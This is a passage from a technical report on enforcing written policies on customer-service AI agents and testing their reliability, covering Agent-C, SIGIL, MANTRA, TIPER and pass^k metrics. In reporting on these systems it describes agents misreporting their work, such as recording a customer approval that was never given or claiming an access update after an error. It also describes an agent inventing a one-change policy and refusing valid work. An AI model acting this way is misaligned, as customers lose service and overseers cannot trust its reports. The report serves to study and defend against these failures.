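3. Z3 looks for some way to continue the trace that satisfies every rule. There is none, because no later call can put an address change before the swap.
4. Agent-C discards the swap without running it, and the model generates another call. If that call is the address change, Z3 accepts it and the harness runs it. The swap can then follow.

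With an open model, Agent-C can regenerate only the call, starting from the tool's name. Companies that sell access to closed models don't expose the probabilities this needs, so Agent-C has to request a whole new reply. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B and found that the agent completed 42.1% of shop tasks when it regenerated only the call and 36.5% when it regenerated the whole reply, which also produced two thirds more text. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C gives the model an error message with the possible reasons.

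The rule above suits only this customer. Without the order number, it would force an address change on everyone who wants a swap, including people who haven't moved. Two simpler rules have the same effect:

```
not Seq(swap_item(order = o1), True, change_address(order = o2), o1 == o2)
Exists(change_address(order = o), o == "first order")
```

The first is a permanent shop rule against changing the address after a swap. Alone, it is redundant because the shop's software already rejects late address changes. The second rule records that this customer wants an address change. Together they block a swap before the address change, because changing the address afterwards would break the first rule and not changing it would break the second. A checker that compared each call only with earlier calls would allow the swap. Blocking the early swap follows from Kamath and colleagues' definition of compliance,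 but their experiments used only general policies, not rules made for a single request.

### Results on τ-bench

Kamath and colleagues wrote rules for the policies of τ-bench's shop and airline and ran 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks three times each. They counted a task as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec and DynaGuard. AgentSpec also checks calls against written rules, but its rules can't refer to the state of the databases. DynaGuard uses a second language model to judge each call against the plain-English policy.

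| Model | Enforcement | Shop: compliance | Shop: success | Airline: compliance | Airline: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |
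| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |

The published summary shows larger gains in compliance. With Agent-C, Claude's compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% and its success from 71.8% to 75.2%. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and its success from 66.1% to 70.6%. The compliance figures include 34 extra tasks in which the customer tries to make the agent break the policy, for example by cancelling someone else's order. These tasks account for about half of Claude's violations. In the ordinary tasks, both models complied about 86% of the time without Agent-C. The summary's success figures are also higher than the table implies, since Claude's success averaged over all 165 ordinary tasks rises from 66% to 69%.

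The weaker model's success rate roughly doubled, while Claude's and GPT-5's rose by 2 to 5 percentage points. With only 50 airline tasks, the smallest of these gains could be due to chance.

DynaGuard made both kinds of mistake. In one case, it let the agent open an order before identifying the customer, then rejected so many calls that the task failed. AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C on airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, though it let violations through. Kamath and colleagues didn't run DynaGuard or AgentSpec with Claude or GPT-5. They also wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so someone with more experience of AgentSpec might get better results.

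Checking also takes time. Qwen3-32B needed an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without any enforcement.

### What 100% compliance means

Agent-C guarantees compliance with the rules as written, which may differ from the policy they came from. For example, the τ-bench policy allows refunds for returned items to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The published rule accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name, without checking that the card belongs to the customer. The shop's software might still catch the error.

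The rule on customer approval has a larger gap. Agent-C adds a tool called action_confirmed to record the customer's approval, and it blocks any change without that record. But the model calls the tool itself, so it can record an approval the customer never gave, much as one agent in the inbox experiment wrote its own approval. *NOMOS* (2026), another system that turns policies into checks on tool calls, relies only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's claims. A shop could also have the customer press a button to confirm.

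Rules on tool calls also don't cover what the agent tells the customer, and an agent that follows them can still fail the task. Claude failed 56% of the airline tasks with Agent-C in place.

### Blocked actions and omitted actions

An agent that does nothing satisfies every Before rule, so a checker that enforces these rules can block wrong calls but can't ensure that the model makes the right ones.

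Blocking an action helps when the missing step is a prerequisite, such as the stock check that agents in *MANTRA* often skipped before ordering equipment. If a program blocks the order and names the missing check, the agent has a reason to run that check.

Badmus and Pandey (2026), in *PowerDAG*, tested this approach on the analysis of electricity grids. Their agent has 108 tools, and some of them report success even when the agent calls them too early. For example, the program that calculates power flows will run on outdated network data without an error. PowerDAG's checker knows which tools must run before which. If a prerequisite is missing, it blocks the call and tells the agent what to do first. Badmus and Pandey also tried giving the agent similar tasks that experts had solved, including the full sequence of tool calls. The table shows success rates on 150 tasks:

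| Model | Neither | Checker only | Examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 96% | 93% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 81% | 75% | 91% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49% | 76% | 88% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 7% | 6% | 9% | 13% |

The checker more than doubled the success rate of Claude Haiku 4.5 and removed most of GPT-5.5's failures. It didn't help the smallest model, which probably couldn't use the advice. The examples came from the same ten kinds of task as the test, so they would probably help less with unfamiliar requests.

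PowerDAG's published rules check only which tools have run and don't compare their arguments. In the shop, such a rule would let the agent make the swap in the first order after changing the address on the second. Agent-C's rules avoid this error by requiring the same order number in both calls.

In the shop, the "email last" rule can catch some omissions. If the agent doesn't cancel the second order but tries to send the summary, the checker blocks the email and can report the missing cancellation. But if the agent also skips the email and stops, the checker has no call to block, so it doesn't catch either omission.

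An Exists rule can detect that case. When the model stops, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace, and Z3 finds that the required cancellation can no longer happen. In the published design, the run then ends with an error. A harness could make the agent continue instead, but the cancellation would still depend on the model.

### Fixing the sequence in advance

The harness can prevent omissions by making the required calls itself. For the shop request, a program would change the address, swap the jacket, cancel the second order and send the email, in that order. It would use the model only for what needs interpretation, such as which jacket the customer means and how to word the summary. The model couldn't omit the cancellation, because the program would make that call.

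Programmers can write such procedures by hand. Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026), in *SIGIL*, generate them from written instructions instead:

1. A model extracts each requirement from the instructions and notes which passage it comes from. A second check looks for anything the model missed.
2. The model arranges the requirements into a graph of operations. Some call a tool, some ask a model for a judgement, and some leave a whole subtask to an agent.
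3. SIGIL checks the graph for errors, such as a step that needs a value no earlier step produces, and returns faulty parts to the model.
4. A program turns the finished graph into code by fixed rules, without using a model.

One set of instructions, on medical privacy, requires an agent to check that a company has signed the required agreement before sending it health data. In the compiled version, the code always makes this check and blocks the transfer if there is no agreement. A model still decides whether a text contains health data, and it can be wrong.

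Dantanarayana and colleagues compared compiled procedures with agents that read the same instructions and chose their own steps. They tested four models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 5, on 33 tasks based on 11 sets of instructions. The agents that chose their own steps met between 26% and 54% of the applicable requirements, depending on the model. When Claude Opus 5 compiled the procedures, all four models met 100%. When two other models compiled them, the figures were between 96% and 100%.

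GPT-5 judged whether each requirement was met. It had access to the program's structure as well as the trace, so it may have given some credit for steps the code was designed to perform. The measure also covers whether a step took place, which is easier to guarantee than a correct result.

A separate test on SkillsBench, which has its own automatic checks, supports the finding. Compiled procedures raised the share of checks passed by 21 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 36 for GPT-4o, 34 for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.5 for GLM-5.2. Three of the models also used 21% to 45% fewer tokens on the 33 tasks. Llama used twice as many, mainly because it no longer stopped before finishing the work.

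Another compiler, described in *COVENANT* (2026), reduced the rate of failures to follow a written workflow by 63% across seven scenarios.

### Plans that the model only reads

A developer could also write the right sequence into the prompt and rely on the model to follow it, but the evidence that this works is much weaker. Dantanarayana and colleagues automatically refined the wording of the instructions over 45 trials, and GPT-4o's adherence rose only from 33% to 37%.

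*PolicyGuide* (2026) isolates the effect of enforcement more directly. Agents given a complete workflow graph as text were no better than ordinary agents at solving a task in all four attempts. The graph helped when a separate checker used it to track the agent's progress. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts was then 10 percentage points higher for the airline, 15 for the shop and 32.5 for telecom support than when the same checker read the plain policy.

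Li, Ning and Kong (2026) show in *The Default Trap* that models do respond to plans. They gave agents plans that differed only in which of two records to read first, when either order was allowed. On shop tasks, GPT-5.6-luna started with one record in 85% of runs without a plan, 91% when the plan put that record first, and 0.3% when the plan put the other record first.

Following the plans did not make the agents more successful. Across 1,080 complete runs with three models, success rates with a plan ranged from 19 percentage points lower to 8 points higher than without one. All the differences on shop and airline tasks could be due to chance, and the largest drop came from a set of only 12 tasks.

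The plans in this study specified a choice that hardly mattered, so there was little reason to expect them to help. By contrast, a plan that puts the address change before the swap could prevent an error. Still, the study shows that an agent can follow the first step of a plan without being any more likely to complete the task.

### When something unexpected happens

A fixed procedure works only in situations its author foresaw. If the green jacket costs $95 and the procedure has no branch for that, it may stop, or it may skip the swap and send the customer a confirmation that everything is done.

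*Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights* (2026) suggests that enforcing a workflow in code can make an agent handle conversations less gracefully. It compares three ways to handle insurance claims with a 55-step procedure, using 200 conversations for each. One used a program to lead the model through a workflow graph, one put the whole procedure in a model's prompt, and one used a small model trained on the procedure. The workflow graph and the small model completed about the same number of tasks, but the graph scored 4.39 out of 5 for graceful handling, while the small model scored 4.81. The model with the procedure in its prompt scored at least 4.78 on every measure. These scores rate conversation quality and don't show whether each agent kept every constraint.

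Fixed procedures are harder to write for compound requests because customers combine actions freely. A shop with ten possible actions would need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 procedures to cover every combination, before counting any constraints customers add.

A practical approach is to describe each action once, in a contract that states what the action needs and what it changes. The model picks the actions for a request and fills in their arguments, and a program can work out a valid order from the contracts and the customer's constraints. If a jacket the customer wants turns out to be too expensive, the program can continue with the actions that don't depend on buying it and return the problem to the model.

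### Writing and translating the rules

PowerDAG needed 112 rules for its 108 tools. Software generated candidate rules from patterns in the experts' solutions, and an expert checked them against the tools' documentation. The rules cover 94 of the tools, and the other 14 run unchecked. Someone also has to review the rules whenever a tool changes.

Models can do much of the rule writing. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the shop's policy, a worked example and a list of the available state functions, and had it write the Agent-C rules. With these rules, Qwen3-8B complied in every ordinary shop task and completed 42.1% of them, the same results as with the hand-written rules.

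Equal scores don't prove that the two sets of rules are equivalent. Kamath and colleagues print both versions of the rule for opening a customer's profile and consider both correct. The hand-written version requires the profile to belong to the customer the agent has identified. Claude's version seems to allow any profile once the agent has identified someone. It also adds checks on six other actions but joins them with "or", so an agent can break one check and still pass if it never attempts one of the other actions. The test could easily miss the first gap, because ordinary customers rarely ask for someone else's profile.

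Other measurements also show that models rarely produce unusable rules but can change their meaning:

- In *ActPlane* (2026), a model translated 607 plain-language policies, of which 28% included a condition on order or timing. The software accepted rules for all of them, two after a second attempt. That shows the rules were well formed, which is a lower bar than being right.
- In SIGIL, between 97.5% and 100% of the requirements survived translation, depending on the compiling model. But only 72% to 84% became part of the program's structure, and the rest remained instructions that the model could ignore.
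- *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted errors in correctly translated access rules. Automatic checks of the rules' form caught only 9.2% of the errors.

According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a model's typical mistakes are leaving out a condition, misstating one, or adding a rule that the text doesn't support. According to *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), ambiguous wording makes these errors more likely, and a simple rule language may be unable to express timing constraints. *ToolGuardian* (2026) recommends testing rules with scenarios written by someone who didn't write the rules, and deliberately introducing errors into the rules to check whether the tests detect them.

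A shop can do this for its permanent policy because people can review the rules before customers depend on them. But customers give constraints like "$80 at most" and "email last" during the conversation, and the harness needs rules for them within seconds. None of these studies measured how accurately a model translates such one-off constraints into rules.

The shop's developers could reduce the risk by writing and testing a few templates in advance, such as a price limit, a refund destination, or a requirement that one action come before another. The model would then only choose a template and fill in the blanks. Before making any changes, the agent could show the result to the customer in plain words: "I'll spend at most $80 on the green jacket, and I'll email you after everything else is done." If the model had applied the $80 limit to the whole order, the customer could see the mistake.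 A missing constraint would be harder to notice, since the customer would have to remember having asked for it.

One-off rules also have to end at the right time. If the customer decides to keep the old address, the rule that requires an address change would block the jacket swap permanently, so the harness has to delete the rule. If the harness keeps a list with a separate entry for each constraint, including its scope and the condition that ends it, it can generate the rules from that list and update them whenever the list changes.

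## Building tests for compound requests

Developers can't try every request before release. Ten possible actions can be combined in 1,023 ways, or 9,864,100 if the order in which the customer mentions them counts. Price limits, failing tools and confused customers increase the number further.

### Covering every pair

Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions instead of every combination. Suppose the shop wants to vary three conditions:

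| Test | Customer mentions the swap before the address | The only green jacket costs $95 | The refund call times out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but any two columns of this table already contain all four combinations of yes and no. The saving grows quickly with more conditions. Ten conditions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but six tests cover all four combinations for every pair. The tester leaves all ten conditions off in one test and switches each one on in a different set of three of the other five tests. There are ten such sets. Any two sets share at least one test, in which both conditions are on, and each set contains a test that the other lacks, in which only one of the two is on.

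Testing the order of mention takes only two requests, one that lists the actions in any order and one that lists them in reverse. Across the two requests, each action comes before every other action once.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions can miss failures that need three conditions at once. Six tests can cover at most six of the eight combinations of any three conditions, and testing a list of actions in its original and reverse order covers only two of the six possible orders of any three actions.

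One condition can also keep a test from checking another. In test 4, the customer mentions the swap first, but the jacket is too expensive. A careful agent won't make the swap, so the test can't show whether it would have swapped too early. Only test 3 can show that, but the refund also times out in that test. The tester should therefore add a test in which the customer mentions the swap first and nothing goes wrong.

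The method also covers only the conditions on the tester's list. Summer Yue's small test inbox, for example, left out compaction.

### Turning a manual into tests

A company's rules also interact. The shop's limit of one item change per order matters most when the customer wants a new address too. MANTRA, the test generator by Anand and colleagues, looks for such combinations in the manual itself:

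1. Software splits the manual into passages, and a model links passages that refer to each other.
2. The software picks a passage that few tests have used, adds some of its linked neighbours, and may do the same in another part of the manual. A sample contains two to four passages.
3. A model writes four scenarios for each sample. Each has a user's message and a starting state, such as whether a product is in stock.
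4. The model writes checks on the trace for each scenario.
5. Separately, the model writes a contract for each tool that the passages mention.
6. Z3, the solver that Agent-C also uses, searches for runs on which the checks and the contracts disagree.

If a run passes every check but breaks a contract, a check may be missing. If a run satisfies the contracts but fails exactly one check, that check may be too strict. A model then judges whether the checks or the contracts are wrong and proposes an edit. The solver searches again, and the process repeats for up to five rounds. A person can resolve any remaining disagreements.

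In one scenario, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The checks required the agent to look up the inventory and assign a warehouse worker, but didn't require the look-up to come first. Z3 found a run that assigned the worker before looking up the inventory. This run passed both checks but broke the contract for assigning a worker, so MANTRA added the missing ordering check. In the shop, the same search would catch a test that checks for an address call and a swap call but not for their order.

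MANTRA's ordering checks, like Agent-C's rules, have a weaker form that passes even if the agent never makes the call and a stronger form that requires the call. A tester who uses the weaker form needs a separate check that the agent makes the call.

GPT-5.4 generated 703 scenarios for the six manuals. Of these, 297 passed the solver's comparison, and Anand and colleagues removed 12 of those by hand, leaving 285 tasks in the benchmark. Agreement between the checks and the contracts doesn't prove that either is right, since the same model wrote both and could misread a passage the same way twice. Anand and colleagues inspected every scenario that passed and found no such case. The solver considered only runs of up to 16 calls, which is enough for the shop request but not for long tasks.

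How the software picks passages affects how realistic the tests are. When it chose them at random from an airline's cabin-safety manual, one scenario had to combine bomb handling, a rapid loss of cabin pressure and the final descent. Choosing linked passages produced more natural requests. But real customers do combine unrelated jobs, such as swapping a jacket and cancelling another order, so a shop also needs some tests built from unrelated passages.

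Many of the resulting tests are small. The average is 2.8 to 6.2 checks per test, depending on the manual, and one airline test consists only of a question about which payment methods a customer has saved. To test its largest compound requests, a shop would have to write them by hand or use larger samples.

### Tests that need no known answer

Writing the correct outcome for every test takes time. Metamorphic testing, a method from the 1990s, avoids some of this work. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, runs both versions and compares the results.

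*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies the idea to agents. Two versions of a request should lead to the same end state, even if the agent takes different steps. Changes between versions include synonyms, paraphrases, different date formats, irrelevant details, corrections partway through, and constraints in another order.

Other changes to the shop request should alter the outcome in a predictable way. The table assumes that the green jacket costs $60:

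| Change | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Mention the cancellation first | None |
| Raise the price limit from $80 to $100 | None |
| Make the agent read a long catalogue first | None |
| Lower the price limit to $50 | No swap without the customer's agreement; the address still changes |
| Drop the sentence about the cancellation | The second order stays open, and everything else is the same |

Reordering the parts of a request can change its meaning, so a different result may be correct. For example, "my other order" makes sense only after the customer has mentioned the first one, and "once all that is done" refers to everything before it. To keep the meaning the same, the reordered version should use order numbers and say "once everything in this message is done".

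Comparing end states still can't detect an email sent too early. It also misses errors that both runs share, such as failing to cancel the second order whatever the wording. Agents vary from run to run even with identical input, so a single difference may be due to chance.

In Gupta's experiment, a program compared each end state with a known target. The results therefore show how much rewording hurts performance, but not how many errors a tester would catch without a known target.

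### Rewording and tool failures together

ReliabilityBench tests two models from 2024, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one task, the agent must book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger named Bob. Code between the agent and its tools makes about one call in six go wrong. It can return a timeout, an error for sending too many requests, an incomplete result, out-of-date data or a result in a changed format.

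Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heavier rewording, and GPT-4o's fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Gupta reports 84.0% for Gemini with heavier rewording and tool failures together. The effects of rewording and tool failures are hard to separate because Gemini's first two figures also seem to include runs with tool failures. Those figures correspond to 155 and 141 successes, each out of 160 runs.

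A further experiment injected one kind of failure at a time, with 80 runs each:

| Injected failure | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Timeouts | 79 of 80 |
| Incomplete results | 78 of 80 |
| A mixture | 77 of 80 |
| Too many requests | 75 of 80 |

Gupta concludes that request limits do the most harm, but the best and worst rows of the table differ by only four runs. Gupta also observed agents abandoning tasks after request-limit errors instead of waiting and retrying.

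The good result for timeouts is also only partly reassuring, because ReliabilityBench simulates a timeout by returning an error without running the tool. The action never happened, so a retry is always safe. An agent that retries every failed call would pass this test but, in real use, would refund some of the shop's customers twice. A realistic test also needs timeouts in which the refund goes through but the response is lost.

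### Where a tool call breaks down

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) changes more parts of the process, but each task needs only one tool. It tested seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 16 simulated tools. Without disruptions, the models succeeded 97.9% of the time on average. Their success rate fell to 86.9% with light disruptions, 72.4% with medium ones and 49.1% with heavy ones.

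| What changes | What it could mean in the shop | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | The swap tool has an internal code for a name | 91.8% |
| The user's wording | The customer hints at what they want, or contradicts themselves | 77.3% |
| Execution and error messages | The cancellation tool reports partial success | 68.8% |
| The content of results | The order record comes back without its status | 45.5% |

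Results with missing information were the hardest, with only 14.2% success. This is partly due to a flaw in the test, which requires the original answer and so fails an agent that correctly reports an incomplete record. When a person reviewed 60 of these cases, the correct answer was at least partly recoverable in all 20 light cases but only 7 of the 20 heavy ones. In the shop, an agent that reports the gap should pass, because when an order's status is missing, it should look it up again or ask for help rather than guess.

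Zheng and colleagues also locate the first step where each call goes wrong, which helps developers choose a repair. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded in 21 of 30 tasks with unfamiliar tool names, and most of its failures came from picking the wrong tool. Adding readable names next to the unfamiliar ones raised this to 30 of 30, though that largely undoes the disruption. On 30 tasks with difficult user wording, many errors that seemed to come from wrong arguments began with the wrong tool. Telling the model to reason about the arguments left its successes unchanged at 21 of 30.

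Zheng and colleagues then combined disruptions in five pairs. On average, the combination was harder than either disruption alone:

| Severity | Average of the two alone | Harder of the two alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 75.4% | 62.1% | 44.8% |
| Heavy | 50.7% | 29.2% | 20.0% |

They conclude that testers can't predict the result for a combination from the results for its parts. That seems right for individual pairs. At the heavy level, combining vague tool descriptions with a distracting request gave a success rate 11 points higher than the harder of the two disruptions alone. Two other pairs, both of which included competing values in the tool's result, had much lower success rates than either of their parts.

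The averages are less surprising, because the product rule also predicts a lower success rate for a combination. They imply a success rate of about 89% for the easier disruption at the medium level and 72% at the heavy level. Multiplying these by the success rates for the harder disruption gives roughly 55% and 21%, while the measured rates were 45% and 20%. So the product rule is close for heavy disruptions but overestimates success for medium ones. A shop can use it for a first guess, but should directly test any combination that could cost a customer money.

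### Searching for difficult customers

Most simulated customers are cooperative. They answer questions clearly and want the agent to succeed. Testers can write harder ones by hand, but they may not guess which behavior troubles a particular agent. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, search for such customers automatically. Their method, TIPER, works in rounds:

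1. The agent handles a batch of tasks, usually ten, with a model playing the current customer.
2. Another model reads the conversations and rewrites the customer's behavior to make the agent fail more often. It may not change what the customer wants or knows.
3. A filter rejects descriptions that are unrealistic, tied to one task or too similar to earlier ones.
4. The new customer survives if the agent does worse on the same batch, and if the customer's own mistakes affect at most 5% of the failed runs on a second set of tasks.

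After 15 rounds, the researchers take the customer who gave the agent the most trouble and test the agent on tasks that the search never used. These were some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Tasks | Success with the default customer | Success with the evolved customer | Drop in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 81.5% | 56.2% | 25 (12 to 39) |
| Delivery orders | 66.7% | 41.7% | 25 (15 to 35) |
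| Airline | 86.7% | 76.7% | 10 (−7 to 28) |
| Shop | 78.4% | 71.6% | 7 (−6 to 20) |
| Banking | 33.3% | 27.5% | 6 (−8 to 20) |

The last three intervals include zero, so those drops could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for telecom, where Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six more agents, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2. Every one did worse, by 13 to 40 points.

The effect depends heavily on the model that plays the customer. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Claude Sonnet 5 followed the same customer description in the telecom tasks, GPT-5.4's success fell by 4 or 5 points instead of 25. The search had tuned the description with GPT-5.4 playing the customer, and other models may act it out differently. Real customers may also behave differently, so the 25-point drop does not predict what will happen after release. The failed conversations are still useful because a developer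 can read them to see what the agent did wrong.

Xie and colleagues describe a category of failure that fits the shop closely, which they call "premature partial-match commit". An order contains several things to settle, but the agent takes an action it can't repeat or undo as soon as the customer confirms one of them. In the shop, the customer says yes to the green jacket, and the agent makes the swap before it learns about the new address.

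The customer that TIPER evolved for shop tasks seems designed to cause this. In its description, this person "thinks in tiny service tickets" and answers broad questions as if they concerned only the current item. If the agent asks whether there is anything else, the customer may reply that this is the only item "in this part". The customer gives the full list only if the agent asks explicitly about all changes to the order. An agent can avoid the problem by asking, before the swap, "Do you also want to change the address, the payment method or any other item in this order?"

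In the published conversation, GPT-5.4 failed in the opposite way. The task appears to be the same as the one in *Trajectory2Gym* where a laptop order should have gone to New York. The customer mentioned the laptop first and the address later, but gave every detail before the agent changed anything, and approved the agent's summary. GPT-5.4 then claimed that policy allowed only one change of any kind per pending order, asked the customer to choose, and never changed the laptop. The same model made both changes with the default customer, so it could apply the rule correctly in an easier conversation.

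A developer could afford this kind of search. Xie and colleagues estimate that the 12 main experiments with GPT-5.4 cost $1,500 to $2,500 in model fees, or roughly $125 to $210 each. Filtering out invalid customers also made the search more effective. The full method lowered success on telecom tasks by 25 points, compared with 11 points without the limit on customer errors and 4 without the check of the customer's description. This may be because an unfiltered search finds tricks that work only on particular tasks.

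### When the test is wrong

An agent may fail a test because the simulated customer made a mistake. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, a benchmark with impatient, confused, skeptical and incoherent customers. In 244 of them (28.0%), the customer made an error that mattered to the task. The most common error was contradicting an instruction, for example by insisting that a lamp was the only item to exchange when the task listed two.

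It can be hard to tell a difficult customer from a faulty one. A customer who wants to change more than one item makes an error by saying "This is the only item I'm changing", but "the only item in this part" is true, though misleading. Reviewers checked 150 of TIPER's accepted failures and found that the customer had behaved validly in 148. They identified a specific agent error in 143. But the review didn't include any shop tasks, where the evolved customer relies on this ambiguity.

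Testers should look for customer errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs, and the customer made an error in 10 of the passes and 10 of the failures. If the tester discards only the 10 failures with customer errors, the agent scores 60 out of 90, or 67%. Discarding all 20 runs with customer errors gives 50 out of 80, or 62.5%.

Graders make mistakes too. Anand and colleagues found several kinds when they inspected MANTRA's tests by hand:

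- A check accepted only "123 Main St., London, UK" as an address, so "United Kingdom" would have failed.
- Some checks expected city names in a flight booking, but the booking tool needs airport codes.
- Some allowed only one call to a harmless laboratory test, although the manual set no such limit.
- A check accepted only cookies for a patient who needed sugar, while another passage of the manual listed several suitable foods.

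The solver couldn't find these errors because they don't contradict the contracts. A simple way to catch the second kind is to execute a run that the checks accept and see whether the tools reject it. Some errors may also survive inspection. In one published example, the manual prescribes anti-radiation medication, but the checks as printed require bed rest.

The shop can test its grader without a model. A script performs the four actions in each of the 24 possible orders, and the grader checks each run. It should accept the three valid orders and reject the other 21. A grader that compares runs with a single reference sequence, or checks only the end state, would fail this test.

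Simulated tools may also be too simple. Those in ToolRobustBench need no login, have no request limits and leave no lasting effects. In a real shop, an order can change while the agent is working. If the warehouse ships the parcel while the customer is still deciding about the jacket, the order is no longer pending and the swap fails. Developers can run the same scripted calls against the simulated shop and a test account on the real system, then compare the results, including the error messages.

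### A test plan for the shop

The following plan starts from the shop request in the first section. The software resets the databases before each run. The green jacket costs $60 unless a test sets a different price.

| Test | Number | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Script every order of the four actions, without a model | 24 | The grader accepts 3 and rejects 21 |
| Mention the actions in the original order and in reverse, each in plain, formal and indirect wording | 6 | All eight requirements |
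| Run tests 2, 3 and 4 from the table of pairs | 3 | No $95 jacket without the customer's agreement; the order gets the new address |
| Make the refund call time out before payment, after payment, and with payment delayed | 3 | Never more than one refund; no email announcing an unconfirmed refund |
| Have the customer approve the jacket first and mention the move only when asked about other changes to that order | 1 | The agent asks before it makes the swap |
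| Add enough reading to trigger compaction before the cancellation | 1 | The refund goes to the gift card |

The plan needs 14 different requests, each run several times. The plan's second row already includes Test 1 from the table of pairs, as the request in its original order and plain wording. The row also includes the plain case missing from that table, because the reversed request mentions the swap before the address and nothing else goes wrong.

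The shop should also set aside some requests that its developers never see. If developers keep changing the agent until it passes these 14, it may handle only these 14, much as TIPER's customers worked best with the model that had played them during the search.

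## Measuring consistency and deciding on release

An agent may pass one of the shop's 14 test requests on one run and fail it on the next. Before release, the shop has to decide how many times to run each request, what it can conclude from the results and which failures it can accept.

### Three ways to count success

The simplest measure is pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed. Two others describe repeated attempts at the same task. If an agent completes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

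pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. A benchmark calculates both for each task and reports each metric's average across tasks.

Two agents with the same pass@1 can differ widely on the other measures:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How it fails | Every task succeeds 90% of the time | A tenth of tasks always fail, and the rest always succeed |
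| pass@1 | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

The two agents disappoint equally many customers on average. If eight customers each send a randomly chosen request, the chance that all eight get what they asked for is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% with either agent. But Agent B always fails on the same kinds of request, so the shop can find out which ones they are and give them to its staff. The shop can't do this with Agent A, because it can fail on any kind of request.

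Testers don't know p and have to estimate it. If a task succeeded in C of N runs, they can work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

pass^k ≈ (C choose k) / (N choose k)

For 15 successes in 20 runs and k = 8, this gives 6,435 / 125,970 ≈ 5%. A simpler estimate, (C/N)^k, gives 0.75⁸ ≈ 10%. The simpler estimate is too high on average, but it can still give a score above zero when a task has fewer than k successes.

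### Where the failures lie

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (August 2026) tested 18 models on the Thinkingbox benchmark, running each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The tasks come from a shop, a hotel-booking company, a car insurer and two internal support desks. After each run, a program compares the databases with the correct result and rejects the run if any changes are missing, wrong or extra.

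Claude Opus 5 falls from 66.5% pass@1 to 47.5% pass^20, and Kimi-K3 from 57.4% to 17.6%. The published counts show why the declines differ so much:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never solved | Tasks solved all 20 times | Failed runs that came from never-solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 241 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 128 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 231 | 70% |
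| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 68 | 14% |

Claude resembles Agent B. Most of its failures come from 106 tasks that it never solved, so a developer can look for a common cause in their traces, such as a policy rule the model misreads. Faulty tests can't explain most of these failures, because Kimi-K3 solved at least 75 of the 106 tasks at least once.

Kimi is closer to Agent A. It solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time. Excluding a few kinds of request would barely help, since 86% of its failures came from tasks it solved on other attempts. Enforcing rules in code and checking the work before the run ends are more promising, because they can catch occasional mistakes on any request.

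Kimi's strict count of 13% is lower than its published pass^20 of 17.6% because the published figure uses the simpler formula, which gives a task solved 19 times out of 20 a score of 36%. Claude's published figure is the same as its strict count, so strict counting widens the gap between the two models from 30 to 34 percentage points.

The simulated customer's wording also varied between runs, so some of the inconsistency may come from the agent responding to different messages. But real customers would probably vary more, since the simulated one was always cooperative and never changed its mind.

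### Failures without an error message

*One Success Isn't Reliability* also examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models to see how many would have looked successful from outside:

| What the failed run looked like | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a final answer and no open question | 85% |
| It had also called a tool that changes something | 81% |
| The last tool result also contained no error | 67% |

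A team that watched only for crashes and final error messages would therefore miss about two thirds of the failures. Many of the missed runs had hit an error earlier. In one, a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes. The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, and the agent replied that it had updated the access.

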